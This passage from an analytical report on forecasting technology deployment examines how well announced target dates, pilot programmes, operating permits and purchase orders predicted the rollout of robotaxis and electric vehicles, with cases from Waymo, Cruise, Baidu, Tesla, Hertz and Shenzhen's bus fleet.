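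Needing a permit did not always make a company miss its target date. Waymo (2025) still had to expand its permits when it announced its San Diego service, and Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported the final approval only eleven days before the opening. But California already had a procedure for approving driverless services, which Waymo had been through, whereas Washington would have had to pass a law first. Waymo was more careful about Baltimore. In December 2025, Waymo (2025) spoke of working with officials there "to create a regulatory path" and gave no date.

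Waymo's Detroit plan either failed for a different reason or was just slower. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported the start of tests without drivers in October, and *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit's Robotaxi Race* (WJR, 2026) described them as still under way a month later. Snow is probably a factor, since Waymo had no commercial service in a city with regular heavy snow when it announced Detroit.

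### Carmakers' electric targets

Carmakers made their most ambitious promises about electric vehicles around 2021, when sales were growing fastest, and withdrew many of them within three years. The table lists the best-known reversals and one earlier case.

| Carmaker | Target | Set | Dropped or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault–Nissan | 1.5 million electric cars sold in total by 2016 | 2011 | 2013 |
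| Tesla | 20 million cars a year by 2030 | 2020 | May 2024 |
| Ford of Europe | Only electric passenger cars by 2030 | February 2021 | 2024 |
| Volvo | Only fully electric cars by 2030 | March 2021 | September 2024 |
| Mercedes-Benz | All-electric by 2030 "where market conditions allow" | July 2021 | February 2024 |
| Ford | 2 million electric vehicles a year by the end of 2026 | 2022 | July 2023 |
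| GM | 400,000 electric vehicles built in North America from 2022 to mid-2024 | 2022 | October 2023 |
| Toyota | 1.5 million battery-electric cars in 2026 | 2023 | September 2024 |

These cases were listed because they failed, so they can't be used to calculate a completion rate. Carmakers do meet some targets. BYD, the Chinese manufacturer of electric cars and plug-in hybrids, aimed to sell about 3.6 million vehicles in 2024 and sold about 4.3 million. The next year it aimed for 5.5 million, cut the target to 4.6 million in September and narrowly met the lower target. Tesla aimed to deliver 500,000 cars in 2020 and fell short by fewer than 500.

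Sales of electric cars grew rapidly between 2020 and 2024, the same years in which most of the targets in the table collapsed. According to the International Energy Agency, worldwide sales, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 3 million to more than 17 million over that period. Their share of new cars rose from about 4% to more than 20%. The contrast is even sharper for Renault–Nissan. The alliance had sold only about 425,000 electric cars by the end of 2016, or 28% of its target, but worldwide sales reached about 2 million in 2018 alone.

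One reason for the mismatch is that other firms made most of the sales. China accounted for almost two-thirds of the world's electric car sales in 2024, and Chinese makers supplied most of those cars. A target from Ford or Volvo was a claim about that firm's share and its home markets as well as about electric cars, and the withdrawals were better evidence about the firms and those markets than about electric cars in general. European sales stagnated in 2024 after several governments, including Germany's, cut subsidies, and carmakers that depended on Europe lowered their targets that year.

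A company can also withdraw a target early enough for forecasters to revise their estimates, as Volvo did when it gave up its 2030 date more than five years ahead. Some targets are conditional and need no withdrawal. Mercedes-Benz had promised to go all-electric only where the market allowed, so slow sales released it from the promise without any formal change.

### Products that arrive late or never

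Software companies were announcing products too early long before carmakers did, and the industry calls such products vaporware. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) examines whether firms do this on purpose. A firm may miss its date simply because development takes longer than anyone expects. The paper models a deliberate alternative, in which a firm announces a date it knows is too early so that a rival will think the market is taken and stay out. Product announcements in the software industry showed a pattern consistent with the model.

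This fits Farrell's result that costless announcements can influence who enters a market. It also means that errors in announced dates need not cancel out over many announcements, since a firm that wants to deter rivals will announce dates that are too early. But the evidence about intent is indirect, because data on lateness alone cannot show whether a firm lied or was too optimistic.

Companies would announce deliberately early dates more often if missing them had no consequences. One consequence is a lower share price. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, found that when companies admitted a product would be late, their shares lost 5.25% on average, after adjustment for market movements. That is a significant loss for an established company with one delayed product, but it is probably a weak deterrent for a company whose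 share price depends on hopes for a distant technology, because announcing the early date may already have raised the price by more.

*New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value* (Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha, 2007) found that share prices rose in the short run only after announcements that gave specific details. Investors evidently regard detail as a sign of seriousness, but their reaction does not prove that companies keep detailed promises more often. Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis by 2020 gave a specific number and date, and it did not come true.

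### Telling the kept promises from the broken ones

Announcements can improve forecasts of deployment, as Waymo's cities show. In 2026, Waymo opened only in cities that it had announced months beforehand. A city with no announcement by the end of 2025 was therefore very unlikely to have Waymo's robotaxis within a year. As with grid connections for power plants, the absence of an announcement was strong evidence against deployment, and its presence was moderate evidence for it.

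The twenty promises about driverless vehicles in the first two tables can also be sorted by details that seem to make a promise credible. A promise counts as kept here only if the firm delivered it on time.

| Feature of the promise | Kept, with the feature | Kept, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline less than 15 months away | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Named city | 7 of 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Stated quantity | 0 of 2 | 7 of 18 |
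| Announcer already sells the same service elsewhere | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Three of the four features look like excellent predictors, but they nearly always occur together. All seven kept promises came from Waymo, named a city, had a near deadline and followed a working service elsewhere. Only two cases help separate the features' effects. Waymo's 2018 promise had a near date and a named city but no earlier service behind it, and Waymo failed to deliver driverless rides on time. Its Washington promise had a named city and an earlier service but a more distant date, and it failed for legal reasons. Two cases are too few to show which feature matters most. The 15-month limit also happens to suit the data, since Miami would fall on the other side of it if measured from December 2024.

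A promise that includes a number is harder to keep than one that doesn't, which a service with dozens of cars can satisfy. This may be why Lyft and Tesla, the only two firms that gave a number, fell furthest short. Waymo has since given one too. Its co-chief executive said in 2025 that it would offer a million trips a week by the end of 2026, according to DBusiness' *Waymo to Bring its Autonomous Vehicle Service to Metro Detroit in 2026* (2025). Herger estimated about 4 million trips a month in September, or roughly 0.9 million a week. That estimate assumes that cars elsewhere are nearly as busy as those in San Francisco, so it may be high, but Waymo was clearly close to its target.

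The best evidence for the fourth feature comes from one company in one year. In 2020, Tesla delivered 99.9% of the half-million cars it had promised and none of the million robotaxis. Both targets were large and near-term, and both came from the same chief executive. The difference was that Tesla had been building cars for more than a decade and had never run a robotaxi. Tesla's general reputation would not have shown which promise to believe. Waymo's reputation would not have helped either, because its missed 2018 launch and unfilled minivan order would have made its 2026 dates look doubtful.

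When a firm promises something it has never done, its target date is best read as the earliest plausible one. Every such promise in the driverless table was met late or not at all. A target date for repeating what the firm already does deserves much more trust, though it is worth checking whether the plan still needs approval from outside the firm.

This advice is based on a small sample. If Waymo's ten cities were independent trials, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The real uncertainty is wider because the cities were not independent, as four of them opened on the same day with the same technology.

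## Pilot programmes and operating permits

Waymo's 2026 openings followed a pilot in Phoenix that began nine years earlier. A pilot is much harder for a firm to undertake than an announcement, because the firm has to run its machines in public, where people can see them fail. Many pilots also need a permit, so at least one official with no financial stake in the firm has looked at the plan. A pilot should therefore be better evidence of deployment than a target date, but how much better depends on what the firm is testing.

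### What each kind of trial can show

In a staged demonstration, the firm chooses the route, the time and often the passengers. A pilot with staff on board runs in ordinary conditions, but a trained person can intervene when the machine makes a mistake. In a pilot without staff on board, people may still help from a control room. A small commercial service sells rides to the public within a limited area.

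| Kind of trial | Feasibility | Safety | Cost per unit | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | The machine can do the task once | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pilot with staff | How often staff must step in | Common errors, though staff prevent the worst results | Little, because the wages remain | Whether people are curious |
| Pilot without staff | The machine can do the whole task in one area | Rate of minor crashes | Cost of remote help and repairs at small volume | Whether people will ride alone |
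| Small commercial service | The machine can do it day after day | Rate of injuries, after enough miles | Income and cost per ride at small volume | Whether people pay and come back |

A trial can show that a machine is competent without showing that it is safe. RAND, an American research institute, compares a short trial to the road test for a driving licence, which can show that someone has basic driving skills but not how safely they will drive.

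A successful pilot can still be a poor guide to deployment at scale. The firm picks the site, and Phoenix, with its wide streets and dry weather, is an easier place to drive than most. The firm can afford to overstaff a small operation. If 40 people clean, charge and monitor 20 cars, the pilot may run well, but 2,000 cars would need 4,000 people unless each person could look after more cars. The first riders are volunteers who like new technology, and ordinary commuters may be less enthusiastic. Some failures are so rare that a small fleet will probably never encounter them.

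### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Suppose that F is the probability of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the cars must go so far that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

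(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ F

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fatality rate per mile, F, is 0.0000000109. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the required distance, n, is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

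Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below the human rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not prove this kind of safety before release. Injuries are a more practical measure because they are far more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million injury-free miles would show that the injury rate is below the human rate.

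Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and the company had previously put its pace at over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it passed the first calculation's 275 million miles around early July 2026.

That does not complete the proof, because the 275 million figure assumes that nobody has died. Kalra and Paddock's general formula raises it to about 435 million miles after one death and about 580 million after two. The human benchmark also covers every kind of American road, whereas Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limit that analysts have raised, according to Quartz (2026). City roads have fewer deaths per mile than rural ones, so a fair comparison would probably require more miles. The formula also assumes that the driver stays the same over all the miles, but Waymo keeps revising its software.

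Waymo's published studies mostly measure more common crashes instead. In a journal paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Over the full 220 million miles, Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its online dashboard puts the difference at 47 crashes, so its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. Chance could not plausibly explain this gap. Waymo chose the human benchmark itself, and that choice affects the result, but the benchmark would have to be wildly wrong to erase the difference.

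The evidence on deaths alone is much thinner. At the average American rate, 220 million miles of driving would result in about 2.4 deaths, and a fleet no safer than average would still have a 9% chance of having none. Waymo could gather even this much evidence only by running thousands of cars, so a pilot is unlikely to show in advance whether a fleet will have fewer deaths than average.

### Waymo in Phoenix

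Waymo took more than three years to go from its first public riders in Phoenix to a driverless service that anyone there could use.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First public riders, with a trained person at the wheel | April 2017 | – |
| Tests on public roads with nobody at the wheel | November 2017 | 7 months |
| Paid service, with trained drivers | December 2018 | 13 months |
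| Free driverless rides for some riders | Late 2019 | About a year |
| Driverless service open to the public in some suburbs | October 2020 | About a year |
| Driverless rides in downtown Phoenix | 2022 | About two years |
| Freeway rides | November 2025 | About three years |

Waymo took 20 months to attract riders and start charging them, and another 22 months to remove the driver from the public service. It had already run cars with empty driver's seats before the paid service began, but a dependable driverless service came three years after its first driverless trip.

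Waymo also accumulated its early mileage slowly, announcing its first million driverless miles in February 2023, nearly six years after its first riders. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions over that distance of a kind that drivers would normally report to the police. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the expected number would be 1.9. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions of a crash, but a million miles was clearly too few to show whether Waymo was safer than an ordinary driver.

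Over the next three years, the total grew to 220 million miles, doubling about every five months. Phoenix accounts for 80.6 million of those miles, more than any other city. A forecast based on the pilot's early pace would have been far too low by 2026, but it would also have been a mistake to expect mass use soon after the first car ran with an empty driver's seat in 2017.

### Cruise in San Francisco

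GM's subsidiary Cruise was already charging for driverless rides in San Francisco when robotaxis gained full access to the city in August 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023). On 10 August, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed Cruise to operate 300 driverless cars in San Francisco, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023), a trade association's news digest. That same month, the DMV halved the number after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine.

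Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023) reports that on 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a hit-and-run driver had struck her. Hull and Welch (2023), in *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*, describe a series of high-profile accidents before the suspension. On 24 October, 75 days after the city-wide permission, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, which returned it to the legal position it had held years earlier. GM stopped funding the service the following year.

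California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds for the suspension. Three concern danger to the public, including a finding that the cars were not safe for public operation. The fourth is that the company misrepresented safety information. KQED, a local broadcaster, reports that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the October collision. More test driving would not have shown how the company would treat a regulator after a serious crash.

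Cruise also could not have built up a convincing record on deaths in the time it had. Its 300 cars, driving nonstop at the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed, would have needed more than four years to cover 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. The backlash in San Francisco fell mainly on Cruise, and Waymo kept its permission and continued to grow there.

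### Baidu in Wuhan

The Chinese search company Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022 through its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, and the city became its largest driverless operation in China. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return after a shutdown, puts the Wuhan service area at 3,000 square kilometres and peak use at 20 rides per car per day. In August 2025, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said a car in Wuhan now broke even.

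Wuhan therefore seemed to have passed the tests that most pilots never reach. But *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), points out that break-even meant only that a car's fares covered its direct operating costs, so the service as a whole could still lose money.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. Some stalled on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Baidu stopped taking ride orders across the city the next day.

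The police reported no injuries, so the worst failure in the pilot's history would hardly affect statistics on deaths and injuries. The outage also broke the mileage calculation's assumption that each mile is a separate trial, because a fault in a shared computer system can stop every car at once, however well each one drives. With five cars on the road, it would have been a nuisance. Wang suggests in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that such failures may be harder for operators to handle than isolated traffic accidents.

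The service has only partly resumed. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese technology news item from 3 August, reported that people could hail cars again in three districts. FintecDaily found that users completed trips in one of these districts but waited a long time without getting a car in another. By September, Baidu had not published the cause of the failure. In November, Huxiu reported a reply from city officials that Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot. The August rides may have been a limited trial that officials did not count as commercial service. Either way, eight months after the outage, service in Baidu's showcase city was still well below its former level.

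Baidu continued to expand elsewhere and said that driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170% in the third quarter of 2026 over the previous quarter. It did not disclose the number of cars there or the rides per car, so the rise could reflect busier cars or more of them. Huxiu points out that once a fleet covers the busiest area, each new car takes some of its rides from the others. Total orders can then keep growing while each car earns less.

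### Permits as an indicator

A driverless service cannot legally open without a permit, so the lack of one is strong evidence that it will not open soon, as London and Washington showed. Holding a permit is weaker evidence that a large service will follow. By the time of the Cruise suspension, California had granted deployment permits for automated vehicles to four companies: Cruise, Mercedes-Benz, Nuro and Waymo. Three years later, only Waymo had a large driverless service. Four companies is a very small sample, but Cruise and Waymo also received their city-wide permission on the same day, so that permission could not have helped anyone predict which of the two would succeed.

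The terms of a permit also matter. A permit for tests with a safety driver shows little more than that officials consider supervised cars tolerable. A driverless permit shows that they accept some risk to the public, a decision they will probably have to defend if something goes wrong. Limits on fleet size, and changes to them, are also informative. The DMV made Cruise halve its fleet about two months before it stopped the service, while the company was still telling investors about growth.

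Regulators can also withdraw permission from firms that have done nothing wrong. After the Wuhan outage, the Chinese government stopped issuing new licences for highly automated cars and halted expansion and new test projects. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the halt also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that authorisations were back in force. A forecaster who treated several Chinese firms' expansion plans as independent would have underestimated the chance that they would all stall together.

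### Shenzhen's electric buses

Some pilot programmes lead to mass use. In 2009, the Chinese government began subsidising electric and hybrid vehicles in selected cities under the Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles programme. It planned to add about ten cities a year for three years, with each city putting about 1,000 vehicles on the road, mostly in public fleets such as buses and taxis. The programme grew to 25 cities, but most missed their targets.

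Shenzhen, one of the pilot cities, went much further. Its entire fleet of 16,359 buses was electric by the end of 2017, according to Autocar Professional's *China's Shenzhen becomes world's first city to electrify entire 16,359-strong bus fleet* (2018). The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that 62.5% of the city's taxis were electric as well. Shenzhen took about eight years to replace its buses. Waymo took roughly as long to expand from its first Phoenix riders to five metropolitan areas, where robotaxis still carried only a small share of the traffic.

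Money was one difference. Before 2016, a 12-metre electric bus in Shenzhen came with a government subsidy of $150,000, more than half its price, according to WRI, an environmental research institute. The subsidy may not have been essential, since WRI also cites studies suggesting that electric buses can compete with diesel over their lifetimes without subsidies. But savings on running costs build up over many years, and the operator has to pay for the bus at the start. Leasing eased that problem, and the World Bank's *Electrification of Public Transport* describes one arrangement that covers the whole vehicle and another that treats the bus and its battery separately.

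The city also built charging stations alongside the fleet. By 2018, it had 510 stations with 8,000 charging poles, about one for every two buses. Buses run fixed routes and return to the same terminals, so planners knew where to put the chargers. A private driver who chose an electric car in 2012 could not count on finding a charger.

*Case Study* (Berlin, Zhang and Chen, 2020) describes three major bus operators in Shenzhen. Three companies under one city government are much easier to coordinate than a million households, and each could order buses by the hundred and train its mechanics once.

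The technology itself was less uncertain, since motors and batteries were already in commercial use, passengers already rode the buses, and a human still drove. The main uncertainty was the battery, because replacing one cost nearly half the price of a bus. The manufacturers took on that risk, a costly commitment in itself, through lifetime warranties on batteries, motors and control systems, as the Cities Climate Finance Leadership Alliance describes.

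The main obstacles to electric buses were therefore cost and charging, and a determined government could pay to remove both. Cruise needed a proven safety record, which no subsidy could have produced in 75 days. A pilot is a better predictor of large-scale deployment when its sponsor can remove the remaining obstacles.

### Which features of a pilot carry information

A firm that doubts its software has good reason to keep staff on the vehicle, because they can help prevent a crash. Uber never took the safety drivers out of its own cars and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. But removing the staff doesn't guarantee success. Argo AI, a start-up backed by Ford, ran test cars without drivers in 2022 and closed the same year, and Cruise ran a driverless service for the public before it failed. The number of people in the control room also matters, since a firm that replaces each driver with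 a remote operator saves little.

Paying customers in a pilot are weaker evidence of future deployment than they seem. Waymo was charging for rides in Phoenix almost two years before it opened a driverless service to the public there. People who pay a fare value the ride at that price, but the fare may be far below the cost of running the car. Paid rides are much stronger evidence once fares cover that cost.

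Repeating a launch in a second city is harder to fake, particularly if it takes less time than in the first. In Phoenix, Waymo took 35 months to go from its first cars with nobody at the wheel to a driverless service open to the public. Its Miami launch took about two months from driverless tests to the first public riders. Early access in Miami was limited by invitation, but most of what Waymo learned in Phoenix had evidently still carried over. The number of cities is a poor substitute for the speed of repeat launches. Baidu's count of 30 in October 2026 included London, where it was still testing on open roads, and Hong Kong, where its driverless tests were on the airport island.

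Falling cost is useful evidence when a firm publishes the same measure repeatedly. In 2024, Baidu put the price of its sixth-generation robotaxi at 204,600 yuan, 60% less than the previous model. That removes one obstacle to a larger fleet, but the cost of a ride also depends on how busy the car is. Pony AI gave a fuller account of its Shenzhen service, saying that its newest cars made an operating profit for February 2026, with 23 rides and 338 yuan of net revenue per car per day. Because this result comes from a different company in a different city, it supports Baidu's break-even claim better than another statement from Baidu would.

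A budget for the next stage is often the easiest feature for a forecaster to check, even before the pilot has produced any results. In Shenzhen, subsidies, leases and charging stations were in place for thousands of buses. If a city agency runs a one-year trial on a research grant and has set aside no money for later purchases, the trial will probably end when the grant runs out, even if the results are excellent.

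## Purchase orders, options and reservations

An order is often the first public evidence that a buyer has set aside money to use a technology beyond a pilot. But news reports use the word "order" for anything from a contract with penalties to a refundable $100 deposit. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs to know what the buyer would lose by cancelling.

### Grades of order

| Grade | What the buyer undertakes | Usual loss on walking away |
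|---|---|---|
| Firm order | To take a stated quantity at an agreed price | Payments already made, and often damages |
| Conditional order | To take a stated quantity if the supplier meets agreed milestones | Nothing if the supplier misses them, otherwise the same as for a firm order |
| Option | Nothing yet, but it gains the right to buy later on agreed terms | The option fee, if there is one |
| Framework agreement for "up to" a quantity | To use the agreed terms for whatever it decides to buy | Nothing, unless the contract also sets a minimum |
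| Letter of intent | To negotiate a contract | Some goodwill |
| Refundable reservation | Nothing, but it gets a place in the queue | Interest on the deposit |

One deal can combine several grades of commitment. *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again* (Mathews, 2026) describes an agreement between Uber and Rivian, an American electric vehicle maker. Uber plans to buy 10,000 driverless cars if Rivian meets development and testing milestones, and it has an option to raise the total to 50,000. Rivian had not yet finished the driving system or started making the car. A headline could truthfully give either number, but Uber had no obligation to buy any cars until Rivian met the milestones. Uber's $300 million investment in Rivian, part of the same deal, was a more definite commitment than the order.

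The buyer's potential loss also gives a minimum for its own estimate of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early place in the queue is worth $5,000 per vehicle to a buyer who turns out to need it, and that a buyer who doesn't need it forfeits a deposit of d dollars. If p is the chance of needing the vehicle, ordering pays only when

p × 5,000 > (1 − p) × d, so p > d ÷ (5,000 + d)

A buyer who puts down $20,000 must think the chance is above 80%, but the threshold falls to 17% for a buyer who risks $1,000 and 2% for one who risks $100. If walking away costs nothing, the order is worth placing at any chance above zero. The calculation assumes that the buyer gains nothing from the order itself. A firm whose share price rises on the news might order at a lower chance.

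### Waymo's minivans and Jaguars

Waymo's order of up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans produced even fewer vans than its fleet numbers suggest. In January 2018, Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, promised "thousands" of Pacifica minivans (Fortune, 2018). It had delivered 600 by 31 May, when the companies announced up to 62,000 more, starting in late 2018, according to Stellantis' *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo* (2018). The total of under 1,000 that Jalopnik reported includes those first 600, so fewer than 400 vans can have come from the new agreement, under 0.7% of the ceiling.

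The Jaguar deal went better. In March 2018, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that it would build up to 20,000 electric I-PACE cars for Waymo in the first two years of production, to join the driverless fleet from 2020. Waymo received its last I-PACE in early 2025. In May of that year, it had more than 1,500 vehicles in service and planned to fit out over 2,000 more I-PACEs by the end of 2026, according to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025). Waymo therefore probably received between 3,500 and 4,000 I-PACEs, a little under a fifth of the 20,000 maximum. This is an estimate because Waymo rounded both figures, and the first may leave out test cars and retired cars.

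Neither shortfall necessarily broke a contract, because neither announcement set a minimum. Korosec reported that Waymo gave no terms or completion date for the minivan deal. The Jaguar announcement did include a period, so those cars can be described as late.

Anyone could have calculated in 2018 that the Jaguar trip figure was a best case. Jaguar Land Rover wrote that 20,000 cars could serve a potential one million trips a day, or 50 trips per car. Each car would have to start a new trip every 29 minutes around the clock, with no breaks for charging. Baidu's and Pony AI's robotaxis have managed only 20 to 23 rides a day per car. At that rate, even the full fleet of 20,000 would probably have provided less than half of the million trips.

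Fiat Chrysler kept working with Waymo after Waymo failed to take the minivans. In July 2020, Waymo announced a wider partnership, starting with driverless versions of Fiat Chrysler's Ram delivery van (Waymo, 2020). The terms of the 2018 contract are not public, so Waymo may have paid something to get out of it, but the new deal fits Schelling's point that the parties can agree to drop a penalty.

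### Uber's Volvos

In November 2017, Volvo agreed to supply Uber with cars that Uber would equip with its own driving system. Volvo Cars announced "tens of thousands" of vehicles between 2019 and 2021, and a spokesman put the maximum at 24,000. *Volvo Cars Will Supply Uber With Up to 24,000 Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a Reuters report in Fortune, described the agreement as a "non-binding framework deal", although the headline did not mention this. Uber's head of car partnerships said the number could change with the technology and the regulations, according to the Vietnamese magazine Doanh Nhân Plus.

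Autocar reported that Uber was then using about 100 self-driving Volvos in a trial in Pittsburgh. The agreement allowed for a fleet about 240 times as large. Uber had planned to have 13,000 robotaxis by 2019 and 75,000 by 2022, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles.

Four months after the agreement, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020) cites an email, written shortly before the crash, in which an employee complained that a car had been damaged nearly every other day that February. Uber's engineers therefore had good reason to doubt that the company would need 24,000 cars, but the agreement cost Uber nothing to keep open. Uber never ran a driverless commercial fleet of Volvos, and it sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, a year before the delivery period ended, when the unit was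 losing roughly $500 million a year (Fortune, 2020).

The deal was more informative about Volvo, which had designed a car with backup steering and braking. Its chief executive said that Uber's support helped pay for development. Volvo could use that work in its own driverless cars even if Uber bought nothing, so it too could sign without being sure that Uber would buy the cars.

### Hyundai's 50,000 cars

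In October 2024, Waymo also agreed with Hyundai to put its driving system into the Ioniq 5, an electric SUV that Hyundai builds in Georgia. Waymo (2024) wrote only that the cars would join its fleet "over time". In February 2026, *Behind a Potential $2.5B Deal*, a report from the Chinese automotive news service Gasgoo, cited unnamed people who said Hyundai was looking to supply 50,000 cars by 2028. At an estimated $50,000 each, they would cost $2.5 billion.

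Electrek's *Hyundai is reportedly looking to supply Waymo with 50,000 IONIQ 5* called the deal a potential order. S&P Global, a market-data company, headlined its article *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028*, although the text still described the plan as reported. A list of orders compiled from headlines would have included a contract that neither Hyundai nor Waymo had announced.

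Hyundai (2026) told investors in August 2026 that it would deliver the first cars for Waymo in the fourth quarter, but didn't say how many. In September, its chief executive, José Muñoz, gave the company's first number, "tens of thousands", without a date, according to 金融界's *现代汽车为Waymo造车* (2026), a Chinese financial report.

Muñoz's later statements conflict. On 1 October, he told the Korean news site iNews24 that deliveries had begun. On 17 November, he said that Hyundai would start supplying the cars in December (김, 2026, *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도”*). In October he may have meant test cars, since 金融界 had described a period of testing before commercial deliveries. In early December 2026, the report of 50,000 cars was still unconfirmed, and Hyundai had not published a count of deliveries.

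The plan does poorly on the four questions to ask of any commitment. Neither company has disclosed a deposit, a minimum purchase or a penalty, so the money at risk is unknown. Hyundai could reverse the plan fairly cheaply because the Georgia plant already makes hybrids and Ioniq 5s for ordinary buyers, although the robotaxi version has extra parts that those buyers don't need. The plan specifies a model and a factory, but the only date comes from the anonymous report. If the orders don't come, Hyundai loses a customer for a factory that needs one. *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* (Popa, 2026) quotes Muñoz as saying that Hyundai had chosen to make the most of its electric-car assets while rivals wrote theirs down, so he had a reason to stress how large the new business might become.

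Waymo is in a much stronger position than in 2018. It sells rides in many cities, and investors gave it $16 billion in early 2026. It also needs a replacement for the Jaguar I-PACE, which is no longer made. At full capacity, its Arizona factory can fit driving systems to tens of thousands of vehicles a year. But Waymo also buys the Ojai, a robotaxi with a body built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, so it could meet part of its demand without Hyundai. Waymo seems likely to buy several thousand Hyundai Ioniq 5s. Fifty thousand by 2028 would be more than twelve times its fleet of about 4,000, so a forecaster should want to see a signed minimum order before counting on that many.

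### Reservations and fleet orders for electric cars

Electric vehicles have a longer record of orders that can be compared with deliveries. The five cases in the table are famous, so they are not a representative sample.

| Order | Terms | Quantity ordered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3, from 2016 | $1,000, refundable | About 455,000, net of cancellations, by August 2017 | About 448,000 by the end of 2019, including cars for buyers who never reserved one |
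| Tesla Cybertruck, from 2019 | $100, refundable | More than 1 million by late 2023 | About 46,000 by February 2025 |
| Hertz, Teslas, 2021 | Announced purchase by the end of 2022 | 100,000 | Fewer than 50,000 by the end of 2023 |
| Amazon, Rivian vans, 2019 | Announced purchase by 2030 | 100,000 | More than 20,000 by the end of 2024 |
| Lordstown pickups, to early 2021 | Non-binding pre-orders | About 100,000 | Fewer than 100 before bankruptcy in 2023 |

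Tesla's two reservation lists had similar terms but very different results. The Model 3 list predicted the size of the market well but the timing poorly. In 2016, after the first rush of reservations, Tesla moved its target date for making 500,000 cars a year from 2020 to 2018. It delivered about 245,000 in 2018. The deposits showed that customers wanted the car, but not how fast Tesla could build it.

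More than a million people reserved a Cybertruck, but by February 2025 Tesla had delivered fewer than five for every hundred reservations. The price explains part of the difference. Tesla advertised the truck at $39,900 in 2019 but never sold it at that price. When deliveries began in late 2023, the cheapest version available before 2025 cost $79,990. The deposit was also a tenth of the Model 3's, so it did less to deter people who were only curious. Because the Model 3 list turned out roughly right and the Cybertruck list was more than twenty times too large, no standard discount will turn reservations into sales. Ford relied on similar reservations when it expanded production of its electric pickup.

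Hertz, the car-rental company, announced an order for 100,000 Teslas in October 2021, and Tesla's market value passed $1 trillion that day. A week later, Elon Musk wrote that the two companies had not yet signed a contract. In 2022, Hertz announced plans to buy up to 65,000 cars from the Swedish maker Polestar and up to 175,000 from GM, for a total of as many as 340,000 with the Teslas. At the start of 2024, its whole electric fleet was about 60,000 cars.

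In January 2024, Hertz announced that it would sell 20,000 electric cars, a number it later raised to 30,000, after high repair costs and weak demand from renters. So not all the cars that were delivered stayed in its fleet. Hertz was an intermediary, and its order reflected a guess about what renters would want. Polestar's chief executive told the *Financial Times* that his company had released Hertz from further purchases for the time being, and that Hertz had agreed in return not to sell its existing Polestars at steep discounts. This is an example of Schelling's renegotiated penalty, since the supplier had more to lose from enforcing the deal than from dropping it.

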